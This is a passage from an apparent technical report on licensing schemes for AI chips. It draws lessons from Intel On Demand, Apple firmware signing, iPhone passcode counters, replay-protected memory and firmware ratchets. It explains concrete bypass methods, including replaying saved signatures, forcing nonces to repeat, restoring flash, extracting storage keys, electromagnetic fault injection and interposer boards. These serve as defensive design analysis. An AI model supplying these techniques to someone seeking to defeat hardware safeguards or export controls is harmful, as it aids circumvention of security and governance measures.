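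It is unclear how much of this Intel built. The commercial license has a revision number, and the license count only rises, which would fit the patent's scheme. But Intel's documents leave the description of the revision number blank and do not mention comparing the number with a stored value.

Metered billing gives the customer a much stronger reason to attempt a rollback. Suppose a feature's counter reads 1,000 hours at the last bill, and the customer then uses the feature for another 700 hours. If the customer could restore the memory to its state at the time of the bill, the record would no longer include those 700 hours. The master counter would also return to its old value because it is stored in the same record. The vendor might doubt that a busy cloud company had left its servers off for a month, but it could not detect the rollback from the record alone.

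The main obstacle is that the memory is inside the processor, so an owner cannot simply connect to a separate flash chip and copy it, as in the earlier example. Intel's public documents do not describe any further protection, such as encryption of this memory or a counter stored elsewhere that confirms its contents are current. The license count cannot confirm this alone, because it is in the same region as the licenses, and restoring an old copy of that region would also restore the old count. The documents also do not discuss physical attacks, such as probing the chip or disturbing its power supply to make a check fail.

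### The end of the product

Intel appears to have abandoned On Demand. TechSpot reports that the company archived the project's public code repository on November 10, 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel also removed most of the related documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the system. A notice from Intel (2026) shows that the company stopped taking orders for some fourth-generation Xeons in September 2025, but it made no comparable announcement about On Demand.

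Intel seems to have ended On Demand for commercial reasons. Customers disliked paying to unlock circuits already in a processor they had bought, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the product ever sold well. Intel had met similar resistance to an earlier upgrade service for desktop processors, which TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* dates to 15 years before On Demand ended. Tom's Hardware does not mention any bypass of the license check, but if few customers used the system, few people had a reason to look for one.

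Customers who bought a one-time activation should keep their features if the licensing program ends, because the activation needs no renewal. Ending a program would be far more disruptive for AI chips that needed a new license every week or month, since they would all stop working soon after the issuer stopped providing licenses. Whoever ran such a scheme would therefore have to commit to issuing licenses for as long as the chips were in service.

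### Paying customers and hostile owners

On Demand is good evidence that a manufacturer can put the basic parts of hardware licensing into a mass-produced processor. Intel's chips could check a signed license against a device ID, store it without power, measure use and sign a report. Server companies could distribute the licenses through their ordinary websites and tools. Ansari's judgment that hardware licensing for AI lacks a working prototype still holds, because On Demand ran on a different kind of chip and never had to stop the whole processor. But On Demand makes the remaining engineering look less speculative.

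Intel On Demand is much weaker evidence that a licensing system can withstand a hostile owner. Intel's customers had contracts and continuing relationships with their suppliers, and the most they could gain by cheating was the price of an upgrade. This is close to the minimally adversarial setting that Aarne, Fist and Withers describe. A smuggler with unlicensed AI chips would have no contract to lose, and breaking the license check would restore the full value of every chip.

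Box's 2024 patches added support for one of Intel's protections, a lock that the server's start-up firmware can set. While the lock is on, programs running on the server can read the license records but cannot install anything. The lock is meant to protect the owner from an intruder or a careless user. It does little to restrain the owner, who controls the start-up firmware and can leave the lock off.

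The consequences of a mistake also differ. A Xeon that wrongly rejects a license loses an accelerator but still works as a processor, while an AI chip that did so might stop altogether. A designer of AI licenses would have to make the check harder to defeat and less likely to fail, and On Demand's public record contains little about either.

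## Apple's firmware approvals: saved certificates and the move to nonces

iPhone owners have spent years trying to reuse Apple's signed approvals, whereas Intel's customers had little reason to attack On Demand. Since 2009, Apple's servers have had to approve each installation of the iPhone's operating system, and each approval covers one phone and one version. Apple withdraws a version by refusing to sign new approvals for it, much as a regulator would stop issuing licenses for a chip.

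Most people who wanted old versions back were jailbreakers, who remove Apple's limits on what software a phone can run. Jailbreaks depend on security flaws, which Apple's updates fix. Reinstalling an older version would bring the flaws back, so owners began to save approvals while Apple was still issuing them.

### Withdrawing a version

Most manufacturers prevent downgrades with a check on the device that refuses software older than the installed version. Jay Freeman (saurik), who ran Cydia, an unofficial app store for jailbroken phones, writes in *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* that Apple considered this check inadequate because an owner could keep a phone on an old version for years and then move to any later version, not just the newest.

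Apple's method also avoids a weakness of the version ratchet, which protects a device only after someone has raised the ratchet on that device. When Apple stops signing a version, no phone can get a new approval for it, including a phone that has sat unused since before anyone found a flaw in that version.

But withdrawal affects only new installations. According to the *Apple Platform Security* guide (Apple, 2026), a phone checks its stored approval when it starts, verifying Apple's signature and comparing the software and chip ID with what Apple signed. This doesn't require a connection, so a phone that already has a withdrawn version can keep running it. That makes an approval closer to Intel's one-time activation than to Petrie's license, which expires. If an AI chip used approvals as expiring licenses, it would need a new one every few days or at every start, and its owner would have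 many more chances to reuse an old one.

### Approvals without a nonce

Device-specific approvals arrived with the iPhone 3GS in June 2009. Earlier iPhones accepted software with a general Apple signature, the same for every phone. The 3GS needed a further signature on each of about 17 files, according to iH8sn0w (2012), in *Downgrading iOS*, a talk by a jailbreak developer. Users called these signatures SHSH blobs, probably short for "signature hash." The exchange had three steps:

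1. The computer installing the software sends Apple the phone's chip ID and a hash of each file.
2. Apple's server checks whether it still permits that version. If it does, the server signs the hashes together with the chip ID.
3. The phone checks that Apple made the signatures, that the chip ID is its own and that the files match the hashes.

The chip ID prevents an owner from using one phone's approval on another. But nothing in step 3 changes with time, so an approval that passes once will always pass on the same phone. In *Caching Apple's Signature Server* (2009), saurik pointed out that Apple had used the fixed chip ID where it needed a random number, and called the resulting replay a "beginner's attack."

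Jailbreakers saw the opportunity almost immediately. On June 26, 2009, iClarified's *GeoHot Says iPhone 3GS Owners Should Do This Now* (2009) passed on a hacker's advice to save the signatures before Apple released its next firmware version. Version 3.1 came out in September, and iClarified's *Saurik Creates Signature Server for iPhone 3GS Jailbreakers* (2009) reported that Apple had stopped signing 3.0. By then saurik had saved signatures for more than 50,000 phones, so those phones could keep installing 3.0 indefinitely.

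His server imitated Apple's and sent back the saved approvals. It didn't need Apple's private key, because the phone checked only who had signed an approval and ignored which server had sent it.

The collection eventually covered tens of millions of chip IDs. Whenever Apple released a new version, saurik's servers requested approvals for as many of these phones as they could, although most owners had no immediate plan to install it. Apple could easily block so many requests from so few machines, and saurik later had each phone request and upload its own approvals.

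An issuer of AI licenses could make this kind of stockpiling harder by requiring each chip to sign its requests with its own private key, so that nobody else could request licenses for that chip. The issuer could also limit the number of unused licenses, as Petrie proposes. Apple had less reason to count approvals because a second approval for the same version gave the owner nothing new, whereas each additional license lets a chip do more work.

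### The nonce in iOS 5

Apple's *New Version of iOS Includes Notification Center, iMessage, Newsstand, Twitter Integration* (2011) announced iOS 5 on June 6, 2011, with a test version for developers and a public release that fall. Within three weeks, the iPhone Dev-Team, a group of jailbreak developers, had found a new kind of approval, the APTicket, in the test version. The Next Web's *Apple "steps up its game", new iOS 5 firmware to block downgrades* (2011) quoted the group's conclusion that "replayed APTickets are useless." The group had expected the change because Apple already used a similar ticket for the phone's modem.

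An APTicket is a single signed message that contains the hashes of many files, the chip ID and a nonce. The exchange became:

1. The phone generates a random nonce and keeps it.
2. The computer sends Apple the nonce along with the chip ID and the hashes.
3. Apple's server checks whether it still permits the version and, if so, signs all of these together.
4. The phone makes the same checks as before and also compares the nonce in the approval with the one it kept.

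A saved approval fails at step 4, as the table shows.

| What the phone checks | Saved approval, 2009 design | Saved approval, iOS 5 design |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's signature | valid | valid |
| Chip ID | matches | matches |
| Hashes of the files | match | match |
| Nonce | no check | does not match |
| Result | installs | refuses |

The phone has to make this comparison itself, because Apple never sees a saved approval when an owner reuses it. Checks in iTunes, the program that installed the software, would not have helped, since owners control their computers and can replace the program.

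The phone generated a new nonce each time one of its bootloaders, the small programs that load the operating system, started. iH8sn0w put the odds of a phone repeating a particular nonce at one in about 5 × 10^86, which is 16^72, the number of possible strings of 72 hexadecimal digits. That figure is right only if every string is equally likely and the owner cannot influence the choice, and neither condition held on some later phones.

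### Approvals that avoided the nonce check

At first, owners looked for ways to install software without the nonce check. The APTicket had replaced 15 of the 17 signatures, but the first files that the phone loads still used the old kind of signature. saurik explains that Apple could not rewrite the code that checked them on phones it had already sold. Approvals for iOS 4 also remained usable because iOS 4 did not require a nonce. On one model, the iPad 2, owners with saved approvals for iOS 4 and iOS 5 could go from iOS 6 back to iOS 5 by installing iOS 4 first.

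Apple also had to deal with missing or incomplete approvals. The iOS 5 installer did not stop if it received no APTicket. iH8sn0w reports that Apple corrected this in iOS 6. The iPhone Wiki's *APTicket* describes a similar error in several iOS versions for older, 32-bit devices, which rejected an approval with the wrong nonce but accepted one with no nonce. The first public tool to exploit this error appeared in April 2017, almost six years after Apple introduced the nonce.

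A manufacturer that added nonces to an existing AI licensing scheme could make the same mistakes. To avoid them, its new firmware would have to reject every license without a nonce, including genuine ones issued earlier. The manufacturer would also have to raise the version ratchet, or owners could reinstall older firmware that still accepted those licenses.

Even with these gaps, the nonce made saved approvals much less useful. iOS 6 had been out for months when saurik discovered that all the iOS 6 approvals Cydia had requested were unusable because the requests had left out some of the files. Nobody had reported the problem, and the nonce was only part of the reason. For several weeks owners could jailbreak the current version and had no need to downgrade, and some who did try blamed themselves or their tools when it failed.

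### Nonces that owners could repeat

The iPhone 5s, released in 2013, was the first iPhone with a 64-bit chip. That phone and later models accept only APTickets, so their owners could not use the older signatures. *Downgrading iOS*, a talk given on December 28, 2016 at the German hacker conference 33C3, presented the first public method for downgrading these phones. The method, named Prometheus, reused saved approvals by getting the phone to produce the same nonce again.

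The iPhone Wiki's *Prometheus* reports that certain iPhone 5s and iPad Air units generated the same nonces repeatedly without any interference. If a device generated a particular nonce once in every hundred starts, an approval saved for that nonce would match after about a hundred restarts on average, regardless of how many nonces were possible.

On other phones, the owner could choose the nonce in advance. Phones with Apple's A11 chip or an earlier 64-bit chip calculated the nonce by hashing another number, called the generator. The generator was normally random, but the phone could read it from a stored setting instead. Levin's *OS: iBoot*, a study of Apple's bootloader, lists this setting among the few that the bootloader reads from rewritable memory. An owner who had already jailbroken the phone could save a value in this setting, and the phone would then produce the same nonce each time.

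Apple probably stored the generator because some updates need it after a restart. When a phone updates over the air, it requests approval, restarts and then installs the software, so it has to keep track of which nonce it sent. An AI chip could avoid storing a generator by discarding its pending nonce at every restart and making a new request.

Apple's server could not detect a repeated nonce, because it signed whatever nonce it received. A signed request would have shown that the nonce came from the phone, but not that the phone had generated it recently. The phone's comparison worked as Apple had designed it, but the owner had arranged for the two nonces to match.

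A settable nonce also let owners benefit from a security flaw after Apple had fixed it. They could use the flaw to set the generator and save an approval for the flawed version while Apple was still signing it. As long as they kept control of the generator, they could reinstall that version after Apple withdrew it.

### A secret key and more nonces

With the A12 chip in 2018, Apple began encrypting the generator with a secret key unique to each chip before hashing it. The iPhone Wiki's *Nonce* calls this "nonce entangling." If g is the generator, K the chip's key, E encryption and H the hash, then

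- on the A11 and earlier, nonce = H(g)
- on the A12 and later, nonce = H(E(K, g))

An owner who knows g can calculate the first nonce on any computer, but calculating the second also requires the key K, which never leaves the chip. K is fixed, however, so the same g still gives the same nonce. *The unfortunate state of iOS downgrading* (Cryptiiiic, 2023) explains that developers could set g and read the nonce the phone calculated from it. They could then save an approval for that nonce and use it later by setting the same g again.

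A nonce therefore prevents replay only if the trusted part of the device generates it and the owner can neither choose it nor make the device repeat it. Encryption with a secret key makes the nonce harder to predict, but an owner who can make the device repeat a nonce does not need to predict it. Petrie's 2025 proposal for off-switches built into AI chips also relies on random nonces, so it must meet the same condition.

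The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, was a bigger obstacle to downgrading. It has its own firmware, approval and nonce, and Cryptiiiic notes that it has no setting that fixes the nonce. Owners who reinstalled an old version of iOS therefore had to combine it with Secure Enclave firmware that Apple was still signing. The combination sometimes worked, but a new release could break it. For example, Secure Enclave firmware from iOS 10 did not work with iOS 9.

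In iOS 16, Apple moved many of the system's shared libraries into another component with its own approval and nonce, so that it could deliver urgent security fixes faster. The change also made downgrades much harder. By March 2023, developers had found no way to make the phone keep this component's nonce across restarts, so they had to use the version Apple was currently signing. Cryptiiiic found that with the version from iOS 16.3.1, iOS 16.0 through 16.1.2 would not start and iOS 16.2 froze during setup. He concluded that downgrading was effectively impossible on the A12 and later, except between very similar versions.

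According to iDownloadBlog, owners of older phones could still downgrade because chips up to the A11 have a flaw in their boot ROM. The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs, and Levin notes that not even Apple can change it after manufacture. An AI chip with a similar flaw would remain vulnerable for as long as it was in use.

### Apple's current system

The January 2026 edition of Apple's guide describes essentially the same exchange as in 2011, but now calls the nonce an "anti-replay value." Every update to a device with an Apple-designed chip requires a connection to Apple. The Secure Enclave checks its own software through the same system. The component introduced with iOS 16 still has a separate approval.

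Apple does permit some rollbacks. iPhone users can remove the small security patches that Apple sends between full updates, which returns the phone to the last full update. If a chip manufacturer delivered a license check in a removable patch, the owner could remove the check.

On Intel-based Macs with Apple's T2 security chip, users can also choose Medium Security. The Mac then accepts a "global" signature, which never expires and is valid on any Mac with this setting. Apple acknowledges that the setting does not try to prevent rollback. This option suits a computer whose security mainly protects its owner, but on an AI chip it would let the owner turn off the protection against old firmware.

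### Differences between phones and AI chips

Apple's system depends on frequent contact between phones and Apple. This is a small burden for phone owners, who usually download updates over the internet anyway and install them only a few times a year. It would be a much heavier burden for a data center that had to repeat the exchange for every chip after a power failure, especially if the operator kept the chips off the internet.

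AI chip owners would also have far more to gain from a successful attack. A phone owner who reused an approval got an older version of iOS and perhaps a jailbreak, while the owner of a cluster could keep thousands of expensive chips running without a license. The people who defeated Apple's early protections were largely hobbyists, such as iH8sn0w, who was 17 when he gave his talk in 2012. A government or a large smuggling operation could spend much more and could also attack the circuit that generates the random numbers, for example by disturbing its power supply.

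Jailbreakers also published many of their methods, which helped Apple find and repair weaknesses. Someone who could make AI chips repeat a nonce would have good reason to keep the method secret.

The designer of a new AI chip would have some advantages over Apple. Apple added its nonce to a system already in use and had to support phones that could check only the older signatures. A new chip could require a nonce in every license from the start, so it would have no older format to support.

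Exchanging nonces would still protect only the messages between the chip and the issuer. A device also keeps records that no server checks, such as a phone's count of wrong passcode attempts, and these need separate protection against an owner who restores an earlier copy.

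## Restored flash memory: iPhone passcode limits and replay-protected storage

The iPhone 5c kept its count of wrong passcode attempts in a flash memory chip beside the main processor, and no server had a copy to check it against. Anyone who could restore the chip's earlier contents could therefore restore the earlier count. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) gave the first public demonstration of this on real hardware.

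In December 2015, the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c from a terrorism suspect but could not get past the passcode. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's protections, and Apple refused. Several outside experts suggested copying the phone's flash memory and restoring the copy after every few guesses, a method known as NAND mirroring after the type of flash. FBI director James Comey told reporters, "It doesn't work." The government dropped the case in March 2016 after getting into the phone without Apple's help.

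### Six more guesses

Copying the flash did not let an attacker guess passcodes on a faster computer, because the encryption key depended on both the passcode and a secret number inside the main processor. Software could not read that number, so every guess had to go through the phone. After five wrong guesses the phone made the user wait about five seconds, and further wrong guesses raised the wait to one minute and eventually an hour. Owners could also set the phone to erase everything after ten wrong guesses.

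Skorobogatov, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, detached the flash chip from a test phone and wired it to a connector so he could move it between the phone and a copying board. He made a backup, entered six wrong passcodes and restored the backup. The phone then allowed six more guesses without the long waits. He later made working clones of the chip, which saved time because he could restore one clone while the phone was using another.

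| Method | Time for six guesses | All four-digit codes | All six-digit codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the original chip | 90 seconds | about 40 hours | chip would probably wear out first |
| Switching between clones | 45 seconds | about 21 hours | about three months |

He calculated these totals from the time one round took. The parts cost less than $100, and he expected automation to speed up the process.

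His first copy of the chip failed because the phone used undocumented commands to read hidden areas of the flash. Once he had copied those areas too, the phone accepted the clone. Skorobogatov described most of Apple's hardware countermeasures as closer to security through obscurity, the same weakness as XCP's hidden file. He did not need to break the encryption or extract the processor's secret number, because neither let the phone check whether the count in the flash was the latest one.

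### A license record beside an AI chip

A license record or usage meter in a flash chip beside an AI chip would have the same flaw, as in the example of license 7, and the attack would be easier to profit from. A thief may need 1,667 restorations to find one four-digit passcode, but an AI chip's owner would gain a whole license from each restoration. With Petrie's 6.8-day example license, the owner would restore the flash about 54 times a year. At that rate, a 90-second delay would hardly matter, and neither would wear, since 1,667 restorations would last 31 years.

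The main obstacle would be reaching the memory. Skorobogatov had to heat the iPhone's memory chip to more than 300°C to free it from strong glue without damaging the parts around it, then correct electrical problems caused by the longer wires. The owner of a large cluster would have to do similar work on every board, unless software or a service connector gave access to the flash. The work would be slow, but it would cost little compared with the value of an AI chip that no longer needs new licenses.

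### How replay-protected storage works

Skorobogatov recommended stronger authentication between the processor and its memory. Storage standards already included such a feature, the replay-protected memory block (RPMB). It is a small area of a storage chip that accepts only authenticated writes. RPMB is part of the standards for eMMC and UFS, two common types of phone storage, and for NVMe drives.

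At the factory, the manufacturer programs the same secret key into the main chip and the storage chip. Either chip can use the key to compute a message authentication code, a short value that shows a message came from a device with the key. Unlike a digital signature, the code is made and checked with the same key, so both chips must keep the key secret.

Fukami, Buurke and Geradts (2024), in *Exploiting RPMB authentication in a closed source TEE implementation*, describe how a write works:

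1. The main chip sends the new data and the current value of the write counter, with an authentication code that covers both.
2. The storage chip computes the code with its own copy of the key and compares the two codes. It also compares the counter value with its own.
3. If both match, the storage chip saves the data and raises its write counter by one.

A read works in the other direction:

1. The main chip sends a nonce.
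2. The storage chip returns the data and the nonce, with an authentication code that covers both.
3. The main chip checks the code and compares the nonce with the one it sent.

Suppose an AI chip has recorded in its RPMB that license 7 was the last one it used. The table shows how the owner might try to change the record back to 6.

| What the owner tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Writing a 6 without the key | The authentication code is wrong |
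| Sending the genuine message that once wrote the 6 | Its write counter value is too low |
| Intercepting a read and returning an old reply that contains the 6 | The nonce is wrong |

Fukami and Buurke (2024) point out in *Keyless Entry* that anyone can read the contents of RPMB. This would not matter for a license number, which the owner already knows.

The protocol is weaker when a write appears to fail. *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* (2020), an advisory from the storage manufacturer Western Digital, states that RPMB "fails to ensure freshness of write requests and responses." Hatleback (2020), in *Replay Protected Memory Block protocol does not adequately defend against replay attacks*, explains that someone with physical access can replay an old failure message, making the main chip treat a successful write as failed. An attacker can also make the main chip's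 record of what was written differ from what the storage holds.

Western Digital leaves it to the companies that build the rest of the device to fix the problem by changing how the device starts up and handles errors. An AI chip that reads back each license record before crediting the allowance would need a new nonce for each read.

### A wiped phone restored

Fukami, Buurke and Geradts worked at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which examines devices for criminal investigations. While developing a way to guess the password of a Blackphone 2, a privacy-focused Android phone from 2015, they accidentally triggered its wipe routine. Restoring a backup of the flash memory did not recover the phone. To find out why, they had to analyze the phone's compiled secure software, because Qualcomm had not published the source code.

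The phone kept its disk encryption key in an encrypted file in ordinary flash. The file's authentication code also covered a number stored in the RPMB. After 30 wrong passwords, the phone removed the key from the file and raised the number by one. When the researchers repeated the wipe on a test phone, the number rose from 16 to 17. They then restored all 29 GB of ordinary flash to its state before the wipe. The phone accepted the correct password but could not decrypt the data, because the old file's authentication code matched 16 and the RPMB now held 17. The RPMB therefore blocked the kind of restoration that had worked on the iPhone 5c.

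The researchers then found the RPMB key in plain text in the storage chip's internal flash, which a laboratory reader could reach through contacts that the phone does not use. With the key, they wrote the value 16 back into the RPMB and restored the ordinary flash again. The phone started with its original data intact. They also extracted keys from a Samsung and a SanDisk storage chip used in other phones.

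The design assumed that nobody could read the key out of the storage chip. The eMMC standard requires a key register that nobody can read, overwrite or erase, but the manufacturer had not built one. The main chip computed the same key when needed and never stored it, but this precaution did not help once the storage chip's copy was readable.

The write counter could have revealed the tampering, since writing 16 back raised it by one. But the phone kept no lasting record of the expected value and just read the current one from the storage chip. Fukami and colleagues suggest that the designers may have wanted to avoid locking out owners after accidental data corruption. Even a stored value would not have been enough, because someone with the key could program a replacement storage chip and raise its counter to the expected number. The researchers' main recommendation was to keep the key in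 fuses inside the storage chip's controller.

### Checks that fail or never happen

An attacker can also bypass the check without learning the key. Fukami and Buurke aimed electromagnetic pulses at Samsung storage chips while the chips compared authentication codes. Two of the three models accepted data with a wrong code, and the third stopped responding before the researchers could test it. The equipment cost less than $7,000. Once the researchers knew when to send the pulse, they needed fewer than ten tries on each chip.

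The firmware made this easier by treating any nonzero result as a pass, so almost any disturbance of the result could help the attacker. Fukami and Buurke recommend repeating the comparison after a random delay and accepting only one specific result that a disturbance is unlikely to produce.

Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, found related problems in personal computers. In many PCs, the trusted platform module (TPM), which holds keys and limits PIN guesses, runs as firmware inside the processor. The TPM stores its records, including its count of wrong PINs, encrypted on an external flash chip. Some of these flash chips have replay-protected monotonic counters, which resemble RPMB but hold only numbers. The processor can detect an old copy of the records by comparing such a counter with the number stored in them.

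Simply restoring old flash contents failed on seven of the nine computers in the study. The two exceptions were AMD desktops whose flash had no such counters. The researchers then examined computers that did have them, and found two serious flaws:

- AMD's processor ordered the flash chip to raise its counter but did not ask for an authenticated reading afterward. A small circuit board between the two chips could block the order and send back an unauthenticated report of success.
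- Flash chips from Winbond, a leading supplier, exposed a temporary authentication key when the researchers disturbed their power supply. An attacker with this key could report any counter value.

On an AMD laptop, the first flaw reduced the longest time to find a four-digit Windows PIN from 69 days to 40 hours. The researchers based the 40-hour estimate on a run of 236 PINs that took 57 minutes. Ten years earlier, Skorobogatov had calculated the same figure for the iPhone's original chip. On an Intel laptop with Winbond flash, the second flaw reduced the longest time to find a six-digit disk encryption PIN from 19 years to 20 days.

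The AMD flaw would be especially damaging in a licensing scheme because the attacker doesn't need a secret from each machine. Copies of one cheap board would work on every chip with the flaw, though someone would have to install each one. This is close to the attack Rohlf warned about, one that is cheap to repeat. AMD could fix the flaw with firmware that reads the counter back, as Intel's processors already do. By November 2026, neither AMD nor Winbond had committed to a fix.

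Microsoft agreed to raise its recommended minimum PIN from four digits to six, which would extend the search on the AMD laptop to 168 days. Licensing has no equivalent remedy, because an owner doesn't have to guess anything and each successful rollback yields a full license.

A licensing chip would also need to respond differently from a PC when it detects old data. The seven computers that rejected the restored flash discarded the TPM's records and started with empty ones. This is safe on a PC because the keys disappear along with the count of wrong guesses. But an AI chip that started with an empty list of used licenses would accept those licenses again. It should stay stopped until the issuer signs a reply to a new nonce.

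Sharing a key between two chips makes repairs harder too. The flash chip in one of the researchers' laptops failed, and the processor would not accept a replacement with a different key. The laptop's manufacturer, Framework, offered only a new main board. An AI chip could also become useless because a cheap memory chip had failed. If the AI chip's manufacturer allowed replacements, it would have to make sure that the new counter did not start from zero, or owners could falsely report failures to get their old licenses back.

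### Apple's secure storage component

Apple now keeps the passcode counter in a separate protected chip. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, devices with the A12 or a later iPhone chip pair the Secure Enclave with a Secure Storage Component, which has permanent start-up code, a random number generator, a unique key and tamper detection. The two exchange encrypted and authenticated messages over a dedicated connection. Earlier devices used a simpler memory chip that only the Secure Enclave could reach, but it had no security features of its own.

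Devices that Apple first released in fall 2020 or later have a second version with "counter lockboxes." Each lockbox holds a counter, the maximum number of attempts, a random value and a number for checking the passcode. When the user enters a passcode, the process is:

1. The Secure Enclave combines the passcode with the device's secret number and sends the result to the storage component.
2. The storage component raises the counter.
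3. If the counter exceeds the maximum, which is ten on an iPhone, the component erases the lockbox.
4. Otherwise, the component checks the passcode. If it is correct, the component returns a secret needed to decrypt the user's data and resets the counter to zero.

The component raises the counter before it checks the passcode, so an attacker cannot get an uncounted guess by cutting the power during the check. For the same reason, Petrie's firmware records a license before crediting it.

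A lockbox also does more than an RPMB, which reports a stored number that the main chip uses to make a decision. An attacker who forges the report or disrupts the decision can defeat the check. The lockbox withholds a secret needed to decrypt the data until the passcode is correct, so a forged report of success would not decrypt it.

An AI chip could borrow this idea. Its storage component could hold a secret that the chip needs to run, and release it only after verifying a license and recording the license's number. The counter would have to work differently because Apple's resets to zero after a correct passcode, and a license counter must never decrease.

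### A counter on the main chip

The alternative is to keep the counter inside the main chip and everything else in ordinary flash. Le Roy, Muthukumaran and Tamagno (2025), in *Integrated Circuit Data Protection*, a Qualcomm patent, describe such a design with a counter in fuses. If D is the record, c the counter and K a secret key inside the chip, a simplified version works as follows:

- When the chip saves a record, it raises c, computes the authentication code MAC(K, c, D), and stores D and the code in external flash.
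- When the chip reads the record, it computes the code again with the current value of c and compares the result with the stored code.

If the owner restores a record from when c was 6, the stored code is MAC(K, 6, D). The chip computes MAC(K, 7, D), finds that the two codes differ and rejects the record. The external flash doesn't need a key, and no other chip sends a message that the owner could forge.

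The drawback is that every saved record would burn at least one fuse. Le Roy and colleagues therefore keep a working copy of the counter in the chip's volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The chip copies this value to the fuses only when it shuts down or is about to lose power. A capacitor or small battery inside the secure part of the chip can supply the energy for this write.

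A hostile owner would try to make the last write fail. The fuses would then still hold the old count, and an old record could match it again. An AI chip can avoid this risk for license numbers by burning a fuse immediately, but it can't do the same for a usage meter. If the owner could block the last write repeatedly, they could keep refilling the meter from a single license. Petrie's meter is safe from this attack because it never saves its balance.

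### Inside or outside the protected boundary

Werling and colleagues argue that external counters undo part of the benefit of moving the TPM into the processor, because they put security messages back on wires that an attacker can reach. Three Intel computers in their study had no replay-protected flash but still rejected old flash contents, apparently because Intel's processors have a built-in timer-based counter. The researchers suggest that Intel return to this method on computers with vulnerable flash.

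A license check needs to keep the key and the comparison out of the owner's reach, as well as the counter. The Blackphone's storage chip protected its counter against ordinary writes but left the key readable. The Samsung chips failed during the comparison, and AMD's processor never made the comparison that would have exposed a blocked update.

The simplest security boundary for an AI chip is the main chip itself, with the license number stored in fuses. If the boundary also includes a separate storage chip, both chips and the connection between them must resist tampering by the owner. Keeping everything on one chip removes that connection, but electrical disturbances could still make a comparison inside the chip fail, so the chip would still need repeated checks and circuits that detect abnormal voltages.

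## Old signed firmware on Nvidia and AMD processors

Storing the license number in fuses helps only while the chip runs firmware that reads them. AI chips already in use can also run older firmware that has no license check, and secure boot accepts it because its signature is still valid.

A manufacturer cannot withdraw a signature after issuing it. It could make its chips reject the key used to sign, but they would then also reject every good release signed with that key. A version ratchet is more precise because it rejects old releases while keeping the key valid.

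### Raising a ratchet safely

NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, part of the documentation for the company's DRIVE car computers, describes such a ratchet. Each piece of start-up software has a version number in the signed part of its header, so nobody can relabel an old release as a new one. The chip stores its own version number in fuses and compares the two at every start.

| Software version | What the chip does |
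|---|---|
| Lower than the fuses | Stops, then tries its other copy of the software or enters recovery mode |
| Equal to the fuses | Starts |
| Higher than the fuses | Starts, and can then raise the fuses to match |

Installing an update therefore doesn't block the old version. The owner can still go back until the chip burns the fuses.

The delay is deliberate, because burning a fuse is permanent. Suppose a chip runs version 4 and the manufacturer releases version 5, which fails to start on some boards, including this chip's. If the chip had already raised its ratchet to 5, it would refuse version 4 and be unable to run version 5, so it would be useless until the manufacturer produced a working version 6 and the owner found a way to load it.

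DRIVE reduces this risk by loading the new software before it burns any fuses. It also keeps two copies of its start-up software, called boot chains, and raises the fuse version only to the lower of the two chains' versions. If one chain has version 5 and the other still has version 4, the fuse version stays at 4 and the older chain can still serve as a spare. The bootloader makes these decisions before the operating system starts, so a fault that appears later could still leave the device stuck on faulty firmware if both chains contain it. An AI chip manufacturer could require the chip to do a day of ordinary work on the new firmware before burning the fuse.

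The bootloader also checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature. If any of them is unsuitable for burning fuses, it starts the system without burning them and tries again at the next boot.

These precautions make sense for a carmaker, who wants the ratchet to rise, but a hostile owner could exploit them to keep it down. As long as one boot chain held version 4, the ratchet would stay at 4 while the chip ran version 5 from the other. An owner who controls the power supply and cooling might also be able to keep the conditions for burning the fuses from being met. DRIVE tells the operating system whether the fuse update succeeded, but on an AI server the owner controls the operating system, so a regulator would need the fuse value itself in a signed attestation report.

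An intruder could also disable a device by raising the ratchet above every existing firmware version. On devices with a particular security setting, DRIVE's bootloader prevents this by locking the fuses before it hands control to the operating system. An AI chip that records licenses in fuses could not lock them all this way, because it has to burn a fuse whenever it begins a new license, perhaps weeks after booting. It would need a lock on the ratchet and a separate, tightly controlled way to write the license number.

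### Fuses for many pieces of firmware

DRIVE adds the values of two sets of ratchet fuses for NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA burns the first set on its production line, and software cannot change it. The carmaker can raise the value of the second set later. The first set holds a binary number, so seven fuses can represent any value up to 127. The second set's value is the number of burned fuses, so 32 fuses allow only 32 increases.

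The difference arises because a fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, and going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) in binary requires turning a 1 into a 0. A binary number therefore suits a value that the factory writes once, while a counter that must pass through every value needs a fuse for each step. Thirty-two steps would still be plenty for firmware, enough for an increase every three months for eight years.

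NVIDIA describes two checks, one by the program that loads a piece of software and one by the software itself after it starts. The self-check is useful only if the old release contains it and runs it correctly. The manufacturer cannot add code to firmware it has already released, so on AI chips the loader has to make the comparison.

A processor may have a dozen or more pieces of firmware and too few fuses to give each its own ratchet. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection*, a guide to the company's Jetson Orin computers for robots and other devices, describes a design that instead gives one ratchet of 128 fuses to a configuration file, which lists the minimum version of each later component. The chip checks the file against the fuses and then the components against the file. In NVIDIA's example, an owner tries to replace version 3 of one component with version 1, but the file still requires version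 3, so the start-up stops.

To withdraw an old component, the manufacturer issues a new file with a higher version number, which uses one fuse no matter how many minimum versions the file raises. This would suit an AI chip whose license check depended on several programs, but the manufacturer would have to turn the rollback protection on. On Jetson, the version number recorded in fuses for this file does not increase until somebody burns a separate opt-in fuse.

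### A signed driver without the mining limiter

NVIDIA's restriction on cryptocurrency mining failed because the company signed one release that it should not have. In February 2021, it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum. NVIDIA hoped this would leave more cards for gamers.

According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the RTX 3060's mining limiter used a secure handshake between the chip, the card's firmware and the driver (the program a computer uses to control the card). Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that signature checks on the firmware and driver were meant to stop miners from substituting modified versions.

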